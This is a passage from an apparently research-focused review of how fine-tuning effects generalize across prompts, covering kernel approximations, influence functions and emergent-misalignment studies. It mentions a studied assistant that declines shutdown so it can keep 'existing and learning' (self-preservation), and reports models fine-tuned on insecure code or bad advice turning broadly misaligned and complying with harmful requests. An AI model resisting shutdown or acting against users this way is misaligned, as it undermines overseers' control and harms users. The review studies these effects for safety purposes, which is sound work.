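Even with a cosine of 0.99, the kernel can change in important ways. The bound that Wang and colleagues derive still allows a deviation of about 14% of the kernel's overall size at any moment. A large shared component can also hide changes in everything else. Suppose the chat format contributes 10 to every kernel entry for two prompts, and content adds 1 to each prompt's similarity with itself. The entries are then 11, 10, 10 and 11. If fine-tuning erases the content part, all four become 10. The cosine between the old and new kernels is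 0.999, but training on either prompt now moves both outputs equally. This would matter a great deal if one prompt were a harmful request and the other its harmless lookalike.

The result also seems to conflict with Xia and colleagues' finding that selecting training data with a pretrained model's gradients worked no better than chance until after a warm-up. The two findings may be compatible because Wang and colleagues started from models already trained to chat. The gradients may change most while a pretrained model first learns to answer as an assistant, which is also when it usually learns to refuse.

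Other measurements cover very small changes. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026), a single step on one layer of Qwen3 4B Instruct changed a target token's score almost exactly as the gradient predicted for steps of length up to 0.01, but the prediction failed at 0.1. This tests the effect on the prompt that supplied the gradient, which is easier to predict than the effect on another prompt. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) examined first-order errors only for weight changes of 0.05% to 0.25% of the full weights' size.

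### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that changing a model's features, the activations its last layer takes as input, can hurt performance on unfamiliar inputs. They compared full fine-tuning of image classifiers with linear probing, which trains only the last layer, or head. They then tried linear probing followed by full fine-tuning.

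| Method | Accuracy on familiar kinds of images | Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A tiny linear model shows the mechanism. It has one feature, the sum of its two input coordinates. The output is the feature times a head weight that starts at 0. The only training input is (1, 0), with a target of 1, and the correct output for the unseen input (0, 1) is also 1. Linear probing raises the head weight to 1, so the model gets both inputs right.

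Full fine-tuning also changes the feature, but only its weight on the first input, because the second input is zero in all the training data. Training with very small steps ends with a head weight of 0.79 and a feature weight of 1.27 on the first input. The training output is 0.79 × 1.27 ≈ 1, as required. The unseen input's feature value is still 1, so its output is only 0.79.

The linear account doesn't predict this shortfall. Before training, the kernel between the two inputs is 1, the same as the training input's kernel with itself, so the account predicts that both outputs will rise to 1. By the end of training, the kernel between the inputs has grown to 1.27, while the training input's kernel with itself has grown to 2.24. Updates on the training input therefore come to change its own output more than the unseen input's, and the unseen input's output rises less than the pretrained similarity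 implied.

Real networks show the pattern less clearly. On one dataset, the features of familiar images moved only about 13% more than those of unfamiliar images (0.0188 versus 0.0167 on average). Kumar and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning outperformed probing on unfamiliar images when those closely resembled the training images. Stopping fine-tuning early didn't solve the problem, even when they used the unfamiliar images to choose the stopping point.

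Tomihari and Sato (2024) connect this mechanism to transformers in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* by splitting the kernel into two parts. The first is 1 plus the inner product of the pretrained features, and training the head alone uses only this part. The second comes from updates to the features. In the linear account, the features move in proportion to the head's weights and to the output error. Training the head first reduces the error and enlarges its weights, so a small change in the features has a larger effect on the output.

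Safety training avoids the worst version of this problem because it keeps the pretrained layer that scores tokens, whereas Kumar and colleagues' full fine-tuning started with a random head. Distortion could still occur wherever the starting errors are large. LoRA doesn't rule out distortion. Tomihari and Sato show, in a simplified linear model, that LoRA leaves the first part of the kernel unchanged and approximately rescales the second by a factor that depends on LoRA's settings.

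### Reusing old features or learning new ones

Changing the pretrained features is sometimes right, since they may not suit the task. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice in diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input feature by two weights in turn and add up the results. These networks are simple enough to solve exactly. When many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, training finds the one with the lowest penalty, which depends on the weights' initial size and balance between the layers.

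An invented example shows the consequences for an unseen request. Every training request has a harmfulness feature of 1 and an English-wording feature of 2, and the target refusal score is 1. Pretraining gave these features strengths (s) of 8 and 1, respectively. The unseen request is harmful but not in English, so its feature values are 1 and 0. In the table, β is the weight that fine-tuning gives a feature.

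| What fine-tuning does | Penalty on each weight | Refusal score of the unseen request |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses pretrained features | β²/s | 0.67 |
| Keeps features fixed but ignores pretraining | β² | 0.20 |
| Learns a few new features | \|β\| | 0 |
| Partly reuses and partly learns | \|β\|^1.5/√s (one example) | 0.50 |

The similarity account describes the first row. The model refuses the unseen request to the extent that the request shares features with the fine-tuning examples that pretraining made strong. In the second row the kernel is also stable, so the linear account holds, but similarity depends on the raw input and the model's knowledge of harm isn't used. In the third row, fine-tuning relies on the easiest feature to learn that fits the data, which here is English wording, so the protection doesn't transfer at all. In the last row, pretrained similarity narrows down which features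 fine-tuning might use, but the fine-tuning data help determine which it does use.

Anguita and colleagues prove that a network can't have both the strongest dependence on pretraining and the strongest preference for few features. They tested the theory by pretraining an image network on 98 classes of pictures and fine-tuning it on the other two. Starting with smaller weights in the early layers improved its accuracy, as the theory predicts. They warn against extrapolating to large models, and nobody can yet tell from a chat model's initial weights which row it belongs to.

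### Why long reinforcement learning is harder

The linear account is most likely to hold for a short fine-tune of a chat model with a low learning rate and familiar tasks. It is less reliable for long reinforcement learning, partly because its guarantee weakens as training time grows. Malladi and colleagues also cite a proof that no kernel can describe the later stages of training with Adam when each step uses a large batch of examples.

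Supervised fine-tuning uses fixed prompts and answers, so kernel regression has definite targets to fit. In reinforcement learning, the training data also change, because each update changes which answers the model will write next. A strategy that the pretrained model almost never used can become common and then supply much of the training signal. The pretrained kernel between the original prompts and answers is of little use for predicting the effects of training on that strategy, especially for an agent whose actions also determine what it reads next.

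It is unclear how far this breaks the linear account in practice, because the language-model measurements above all concern supervised training or single steps. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, report first-order errors of only about 0.4% in reinforcement learning, but on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. The number of steps may also matter less than how far the parameters move, and a long run with tiny steps could stay close to its starting point. When it doesn't, the one-step formula still applies at every checkpoint, so developers could recompute the kernel during training and use the current model to predict the next stretch. This is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't forecast the final behavior from the pretrained model alone.

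## Do larger models spread training effects by meaning?

Each model has its own kernel, so two models can differ in which prompts they treat as similar. A small model might connect two prompts because they share words, and a larger one because they share a meaning. If so, the same refusal training would carry over to more rewordings and translations in the larger model. The best-known evidence comes from influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if its developers added one training example or gave it more weight.

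### What an influence function estimates

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the model twice, once with the example and once without it. Doing this for millions of examples would take too much compute, so an influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model.

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the total loss. Adding a new example with a small weight ε pulls the parameters along g, the gradient of the example's log-probability. As they move, the loss on the rest of the data rises and pulls them back. The strength of that second pull depends on the curvature of the loss, which a matrix called the Hessian, H, describes. The two pulls balance when H times the change in parameters equals ε × g, so the change is ε × H⁻¹g. If q is the gradient of some output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, that output changes by ε times:

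influence = q · H⁻¹g

Without H⁻¹, this would be gradient similarity, which gives the effect of a single training step. The inverse curvature H⁻¹ accounts for the other training examples, much as K⁻¹ does in kernel regression. Parameters that those examples tightly constrain have high curvature, so they barely move.

This can change which prompts affect each other. The toy prompts A and C had gradients (2, 1) and (1, −2), so their inner product was zero. If the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the influence is (2 × 1)/4 + (1 × −2)/1 = −1.5. Adding A to the training data would now lower the output on C.

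The formula's assumptions don't hold for large language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so H may have no usable inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which gives the curvature the loss would have if the outputs were linear in the parameters. It also adds a small constant to the matrix's diagonal so that an inverse always exists. The modified formula instead estimates only how the output would change if someone trained the finished model a little on the new example, while penalizing changes to its other outputs and its parameters. This estimate relies on the same kind of linearity as the linear account, but around the final parameters of pretraining.

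### Reaching 52 billion parameters

A full curvature matrix for 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation, EK-FAC, that treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices. These describe how the layer's incoming activations vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means inverting two matrices with 1,000 rows each instead of one with a million. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along each direction these matrices define.

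An older iterative method, LiSSA, needs up to thousands of steps for each output studied. In tests on small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. Both were more accurate than plain gradient products. For the language model, the training sequences with the highest gradient products had no noticeable relationship to the text being studied.

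The remaining difficulty was computing a gradient for every training sequence, which for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. One shortcut was to consider only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query (the prompt and answer under study). That would miss influential sequences worded differently from the query, so for most of their results Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each. They compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them at once.

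### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant declines, saying it would like to "continue existing and learning". The table compares influential training sequences for this query and three others.

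| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant declines to be shut down | News article about a government with no right to "continue existing" | Science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks why its crew must leave |
| Assistant rejects trading harmlessness for helpfulness | Comment on parody containing "a race to the bottom" | Article on designing safe goals for AI agents |
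| Word problem about selling hair clips | Court document about clips on an elevator cable | Worked calculation of an average number of friends |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | Binary search written in another programming language |

For the shutdown query, all 20 of the smallest model's top sequences shared short strings of words with the query but had little or no connection to it in meaning. The largest model's top sequences shared few words with the query. One described a man close to death in a desert, which involves a wish to survive but has nothing to do with AI. For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the relevant information.

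These examples are suggestive, but Grosse and colleagues sometimes displayed the second- or third-ranked sequence instead of the first because it was more interesting. They also excluded sequences whose influence came from just a few tokens, since these often looked irrelevant, and they couldn't tell whether that influence was real or an error. If it was real, excluding those sequences makes the models look more sensitive to meaning than they are. Hired readers did judge most of the top sequences relevant to the queries.

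Influence between languages also rose gradually with model size, from close to zero in the smallest model. For the shutdown query and a query about what water is made of, Grosse and colleagues took each model's ten most influential English sequences and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query. For the shutdown query, this partly repeats the earlier finding, because sequences that matter only for their English wording can't affect a Korean answer. That explanation is less convincing for the water query, because even small models draw on relevant text for simple facts like this. Two queries are very little evidence about how training transfers between languages.

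### Middle layers and long tails

EK-FAC treats layers separately, so it also shows how much each one contributes. In the 52-billion-parameter model, influence was spread about evenly across layers on average. But it was mostly in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation.

Grosse and colleagues then recomputed influence using only a third of the layers at a time. For the inflation query, whose answer was "the Consumer Price Index", using the lower or upper third picked out passages containing that phrase, while using the middle third picked out a passage on trade deficits, consumer confidence and house prices that did not contain the phrase.

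This seems to support comparing prompts by their middle-layer activations, but those activations can still depend heavily on wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors caused by overlapping words peak in the middle layers, even though individual tokens are hardest to recover there. Two sentences with nearly the same words but different meanings may therefore have the most similar activations in the layers that otherwise seem most abstract.

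Influence was also spread over many sequences. Its upper tail roughly followed a power law, with a few sequences far above the rest. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. In the largest model, hardly any sequence had an influence above 0.1, which would make the whole answer about 10% more likely. Typical answers seem to come from many small contributions, so removing a few documents would rarely remove a behavior. Famous quotations were the exception, because their most influential sequences contained the exact passage.

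### When the order is reversed

One result fits poorly with the idea that large models spread training effects by meaning. Grosse and colleagues wrote short training texts about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured their influence on the answer "Zorald Pfaff". Rewording a text hardly changed its influence as long as the office came before the name. Putting the name first removed most of the influence, even though the fact was the same. The remaining influence was no greater than that of a text that never mentioned the office, so it came from the name alone.

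Translation showed the same pattern. One sequence of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. When the languages were swapped, its influence fell to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Their explanation is that a model processes the words it has read from the lower layers upward, but its upper layers determine which words it writes next. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" changes how the lower layers handle the name, while answering who the first President was requires the upper layers to produce it. Different layers have different weights, so the change doesn't carry over.

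Ordinary refusal training should mostly avoid this problem, because the request always comes before the refusal in both training and use. But even when two texts mean the same thing, training on one can have almost no effect on predictions for the other if the model has to predict different parts of them.

### Checking the estimates against real training

Grosse and colleagues list several limits. They studied pretrained models, so their results concern which answers a model has available before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant chooses one. They included only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons, which process tokens one at a time, and left out the attention weights, which move information between tokens. They searched only part of the corpus. Their approximation is local, so it would miss any large reorganization of the network during training. That leaves open whether order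 would matter as much in a full training run.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) had already found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. For very large datasets, even retraining without an example gave noisy results.

Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, avoided the approximation. They fine-tuned Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on one sentence at a time and recorded how the probability of other sentences changed. The effects depended strongly on shared words and weakly on meaning. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", with invented names in place of the letters, the model was no more likely to produce "A is bigger than C" than the reverse. It did much better when its prompt contained the same facts.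 The failure to learn a relation from a few sentences therefore also occurs without influence functions, though a longer run on varied examples might do better than one step on one sentence.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) provides independent support for the trend with size. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens for text that influenced factual answers, using models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. As models grew and trained on more text, the most influential passages were more likely to state the fact in question.

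Even so, a standard word-matching search found passages stating the fact more reliably than influence estimates did. But one more training step on the influential passages raised the probability of the correct answer more than a step on those found by word matching. Many of the influential passages didn't state the fact but made the answer more likely in other ways, for example by making a name more familiar. A passage can therefore affect an answer without sharing its meaning, so failing to find a passage that states the fact doesn't show that an influence estimate is wrong.

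A stricter test requires retraining the model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removing every sentence with a particular grammatical feature, such as reflexives like "himself", from one model's training data. Comparing the two models let them check that the feature had been learned from those sentences before testing whether influence scores would find them. The sentences with the highest scores were relevant on average, but they often lacked the feature. Nobody has run such a test at 52 billion parameters, where Grosse and colleagues saw the most abstract influence.

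### Tracing misbehavior to fine-tuning data

Several later studies applied these methods to fine-tuning, where retraining takes little enough compute to check the results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reported the most negative results. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with up to 230 harmless ones. Both models then complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with less than 1% after training on harmless examples alone. For each harmful answer, Li and colleagues checked whether the training example with the highest score was harmful.

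With the 230 harmless examples, three influence methods succeeded at most 7% of the time for Llama and 21% for Mistral, while activation similarity succeeded 98% and 96% of the time. This may not mean that activations track training effects better than gradients do, because a method could do well on this test by recognizing harmful text, without measuring the effect of training on it. The influence methods might also have done better if all gradients had been scaled to the same length, which keeps a few examples with very large gradients from dominating the ranking. Chang and colleagues found this step critical, and the formulas that Li and colleagues give don't include it.

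Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that measuring influence on one specific answer favors training examples that happen to share its wording. They instead measured influence on the model's activation along a direction that represents a trait, such as "evil". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets that were half harmless and half flawed, with problems such as bad medical advice or insecure code. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, scoring by trait reduced the misbehavior most.

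A much simpler score, which multiplies an example's activations by the trait direction and uses no gradients, did about as well as ordinary influence functions in many cases and ran 20 times faster. This is further evidence that activations can predict training effects, and unlike the harmful-example test, it comes from retraining. The result also suggests that some of the word-matching in small models may come from measuring influence on a single answer, and not only from what the models have learned.

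The clearest numbers come from *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). After OLMo 3 7B was fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. EK-FAC, which corrects for curvature, was only slightly better at estimating influence than the cosine between gradients. This correction, which Grosse and colleagues found necessary for pretraining data, may therefore matter less for fine-tuning.

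Paulo and colleagues took their gradients from the model after it had become misaligned, so these results don't show that the pretrained model's similarities predict the outcome. Some of the effect may also come from how well the model learned the narrow task. When trained on only the least influential fifth of the data, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, down from about 95%.

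The most influential examples also differed between models. For bad car advice, rankings from different models usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, while for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from models in the same family weren't clearly more similar than rankings from models in different families. A developer therefore can't safely assume that similarity measured in a small model holds in a larger one.

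### Model size and emergent misalignment

If larger models connect more distant texts, fine-tuning on a narrow subject might also affect more distant behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this with emergent misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and separate copies on secure code. Each model completed 240 sentences about subjects such as deception, power and violence, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the insecure version scored than the secure one in two training runs.

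| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
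| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had statistically significant drops in both runs. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 across all 13 models and 0.90 for models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Few of the models are very large, they come from different families, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models behaved quite differently, so something other than size clearly matters. Larger models may also learn the task sooner and spend more of the run training after they have learned it. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, while its alignment was still intact. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from code usually appeared only after most of the task was learned, so some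 of the apparent effect of size could come from extra training.

There is also no general size threshold. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on medical advice became misaligned, as did every model Paulo and colleagues trained on bad advice, down to about 1 billion parameters. Bad advice is closer than insecure code to questions about safety and harm, so even a small model may connect the two. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study by Dickson and colleagues (2025) of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models tended to be less misaligned, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

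The influence studies and the fine-tuning studies have similar results, but they measure different things. Grosse and colleagues found that influence became more abstract as models grew from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, but training on insecure code caused no consistent misalignment in models within that range. They also traced the effects of pretraining text, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein changed models through fine-tuning.

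More abstract similarity can widen the spread of a training effect in some directions and narrow it in others. A model that compares requests by meaning should extend a refusal further into other languages, but less far to a harmless question about killing a Python process, which shares only words with a violent request. When a model is fine-tuned on insecure code, the damage may stay within programming if the model learns to write unsafe programs, but it could reach almost any conversation if the model learns to act against the user's interests.

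## Do measured changes follow the overlap between prompts?

If the similarity account is right, the prompts that most resembled the training prompts before fine-tuning should change most like them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by recording activations before and after making models misaligned.

### Recording the shift

Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its coding variant on narrow harmful data. The comparison covers three runs. In one, the general model was trained on risky financial advice and then answered 1,414 everyday user questions. In the other two, the coding model was trained on either the same financial advice or insecure code, the data used in the original discovery of emergent misalignment, and then answered 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark. For every training and test prompt, they calculated the prompt's shift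 by subtracting the activation before fine-tuning from the activation after it. These measurements exclude the answers.

Overlap measures how much of a test prompt's activation lies in the space that the training prompts' activations spanned before fine-tuning. That space was defined by the 128 directions along which the training prompts' activations varied most, found with principal component analysis. Subtracting the training prompts' average activation from the test prompt's activation leaves a remainder. The overlap is the length of the remainder's projection onto that space, divided by the length of the remainder. For example, if the training prompts vary only along the first coordinate and the remainder is (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

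They also measured how well the training prompts' shifts could rebuild a test prompt's shift. They subtracted the average training shift from every shift, found the main directions in which the training shifts varied, and kept only the part of the test shift that lay along those directions. They then added the average back and compared the result with the true shift by cosine similarity. For example, if the average is (2, 0, 0) and the training shifts vary only along the second coordinate, a true shift of (2, 1, 2) is rebuilt as (2, 1, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two is about 0.75.

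### Overlap predicts the direction of the shift

With last-token activations and 128 directions, the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and true shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9. So the activations for everyday questions unrelated to finance moved largely along directions in which the activations for the financial prompts had also moved.

Some of this match may come from a shift common to all prompts rather than from overlap. The calculation adds back the average training shift, so any common shift produces a high cosine. Narrow fine-tuning seems to cause such a shift. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and found traces of the training subject in their activations on the first few tokens of random web text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. In the Qwen models, adding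 the average training shift to a test prompt's old activation brought it closer to its true new activation at layer 32, but not always at layer 64.

The better test is whether prompts with more overlap had shifts that were easier to rebuild. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve that rises with overlap and then levels off. The table shows how much of the variation between prompts the curve explained, averaged over the three runs. As a control, they repeated the calculation with random directions instead of the training prompts' own.

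| Activation | Layer | Training prompts' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 32 | 84% | 3% |
| Last token | 64 | 26% | 4% |
| Average over prompt tokens | 32 | 25% | 9% |
| Average over prompt tokens | 64 | 18% | 1% |

The relationship is strong at the last token in the middle of the network and weak everywhere else. Activations at layer 64, the final layer, are about to be converted into scores for the next token, so they may depend more on the likely first word of the reply than on what the user asked. Averaging over tokens may dilute information that is concentrated at the last token.

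The random control is weak because projecting almost any vector onto 128 random directions keeps about the same fraction of its length. Overlap with random directions therefore barely varies between prompts and could explain very little of the variation in measured changes. A harder control would take the directions from ordinary chat prompts not used in training. If those explained the changes as well, the 84% would reflect how typical a prompt is rather than anything specific to the training data.

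We would also expect a high figure if fine-tuning changed every activation by roughly the same linear rule. If each shift is a fixed matrix times the old activation, a test activation halfway between two training activations shifts by the average of their two shifts, whatever numbers are in the matrix. Harmless training could therefore produce the same pattern. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning acts smoothly on the middle layer, which the similarity account requires, but it doesn't show that harmful behavior spreads along with the shift.

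The cosine also doesn't measure how far each prompt moved. A prompt that moved a tenth as far as the training prompts would get the same cosine as one that moved the full distance in the same direction. The cosine therefore can't test Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis that the size of the change would depend on overlap.

### Answers and neighboring features

Prompt overlap does not measure differences in the answers a model is trained to give. Zhang and colleagues also built two training sets from the same human-written chemistry questions, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Both caused some broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. The prompts were identical, so only the answers can explain the difference.

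*Understanding emergent misalignment via feature superposition geometry* (Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that takes into account the training answers as well as the prompts. Superposition means that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Strengthening one feature then also strengthens its neighbors. If the directions for reckless investing and for harming people had a cosine of 0.3, adding one unit along the first would raise the component along the second by 0.3. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi's team compared the training data, including the answers, with a harmful direction and confirmed that the overlap between feature directions pushes the model's output toward harm.

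Unlike prompt overlap, this account predicts that a training set could spread harm to distant subjects because its answers lie near a general harm feature, even if its prompts are unlike anything the user asks.

### From activations to behavior

Zhang and colleagues predicted behavior from activations, but without using overlap. They took each test prompt's final-layer activation before fine-tuning and measured its squared projection onto 150 random directions. They used these numbers in a regression to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. On held-out prompts, the regression explained 22% to 52% of the variation in harmlessness. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for always guessing the average.

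This regression doesn't use the training prompts, so it can't show that similarity to them matters. It may have learned only which questions are easy to answer harmfully. It also needs scores from an already fine-tuned model, so it can predict that model's answers to more questions but not the outcome of an untried training run.

Fine-tuning did not just return the model to its earlier behavior, so the pretraining prior doesn't explain the scores either. Across questions, the correlation between the pretrained model's harmlessness and the misaligned model's was only about 0.3. For example, after training on insecure code, the coding model scored 99 on a question about gender roles, compared with the pretrained model's 78. On a question about making money quickly, it scored 80, below the pretrained model's 87.

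Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, made the missing comparison between prompt similarity and behavior. They fine-tuned all the weights of six Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models on insecure code or bad medical, financial or sports advice, using 12 combinations of model and training data. They tested the models on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, chosen because a model told to be evil could answer them harmfully. They measured the cosine distance between each prompt's activation and the average activation of the training prompts, using the model before fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 then rated how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were.

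Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers. The average rank correlation between a prompt's distance and how evil its answers were was −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers always became less evil as distance increased. For the same models before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the closer prompts weren't already getting worse answers. This is the best evidence that similarity before training predicts misbehavior after it, and it includes full fine-tuning and other model families, which Zhang and colleagues didn't cover.

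The correlation for individual prompts is probably much weaker than the reported one, because Li, Dai and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged them in groups of up to 20, and correlated the averages. This removes most of the variation between single prompts. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, although many other layers showed the pattern. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful.

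The choice of distance can reverse the sign of the correlation. For Gemma 3 27B trained on insecure code, straight-line distance gave the opposite sign because the activations differed mainly in length and hardly in direction.

Scoring adds more uncertainty. Human ratings of 200 answers correlated at only 0.60 with GPT-5.4's ratings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that results in this field depend on the judge and the scoring thresholds, and that a general loss of ability can look like misalignment.

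Distance was a poor predictor when the meaning of a prompt stayed the same. Li, Dai and colleagues took eight standard questions and either paraphrased them or added random tokens at the end. The added tokens alone changed evil scores by an average of 52 to 74 points between versions of a question, depending on the model, yet the correlation with distance ranged from −0.23 to +0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts gave correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but this again requires fine-tuning the model first. Similarity to the training data may therefore predict which subjects are at risk but not which wording of a request will get a harmful answer, which matters because people who try to get around a refusal usually start by rewording the request.

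Forecasts made before any training can also get the size of an effect badly wrong. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would show an unintended behavior involving pandas 23% of the time after fine-tuning, but the actual rate was 63%. The method still correctly predicted a sharp increase, while checks based on keywords and on the meaning of the training text did not.

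### Facts, where the outcome is easier to score

Experiments on factual knowledge don't require judging harm. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) studied model editing, which changes a few weights to replace a single fact. They compared how well activation similarity and gradient similarity predict accidental changes to other facts, using 1,000 pairs of facts, three models and five editing methods. Activation similarity had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the change, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity.

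This seems to contradict the instruction-tuning experiments of Nayak and colleagues, where gradient distance tracked error better, but the setup of the editing comparison favors activations. Baser and colleagues took activations from the last of the middle layers thought to store facts. Such editing methods change those middle layers, while ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer. They also chose pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise correlations.

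Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, fine-tuned models on invented facts that followed a hidden pattern. In one set, every European place had a crab as its emblem in a made-up novel, and every Asian place had a zebra. They tested whether a model that had learned that Paris has the crab would also give Munich the crab. The training data never mentioned continents, so the model could only get this right by using what it already knew.

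Before fine-tuning, a simple linear classifier was tested on how accurately it could predict the original answer, such as the continent, from the activation for each place. Across 70 kinds of fact, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with success on new subjects in each of eleven models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the original facts, how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text, and the amount of training data.

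A model can thus state a fact correctly when asked, yet fine-tuning can still fail to build on it. When the fine-tuned models gave a wrong emblem, the continent it stood for was more often among the classifier's top answers than among the pretrained model's own. The same could be true of refusals, though Mehri and Schütze didn't test this. A model may be able to correctly label a request in Hausa as harmful, yet not extend its English refusal training to it because harm isn't linearly readable from its representations of Hausa text.

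### Changing the pretrained geometry

All these results are correlations. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, changed the representations themselves. They pretrained 278 small models on geometric relations among 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between pairs of cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test examples combined cities from both.

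The models had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying each city's true coordinates inside the network raised accuracy from 17% to 90%. Shuffled coordinates, which gave each city a consistent but wrong position, left accuracy at 17%, so the correct geometry caused the improvement.

Yang and Park also trained two poor models to copy a good model's activations, which raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy the good model's outputs left accuracy at about 7%, even though the outputs became more alike. Two models can behave almost identically before fine-tuning and still generalize differently after it, so a developer can't predict from a pretrained model's answers how the effects of safety training will spread.

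This transfer worked only when the model was still being trained to match the good model's activations during fine-tuning. Without that training, models with poor representations learned the training examples by changing their representations and did not generalize. Most of this evidence comes from six-layer models, though copying activations also helped in two small language models. In Pythia-160M, accuracy on unfamiliar questions that require combining two facts rose from 26% to 40%.

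### What prompt similarity leaves out

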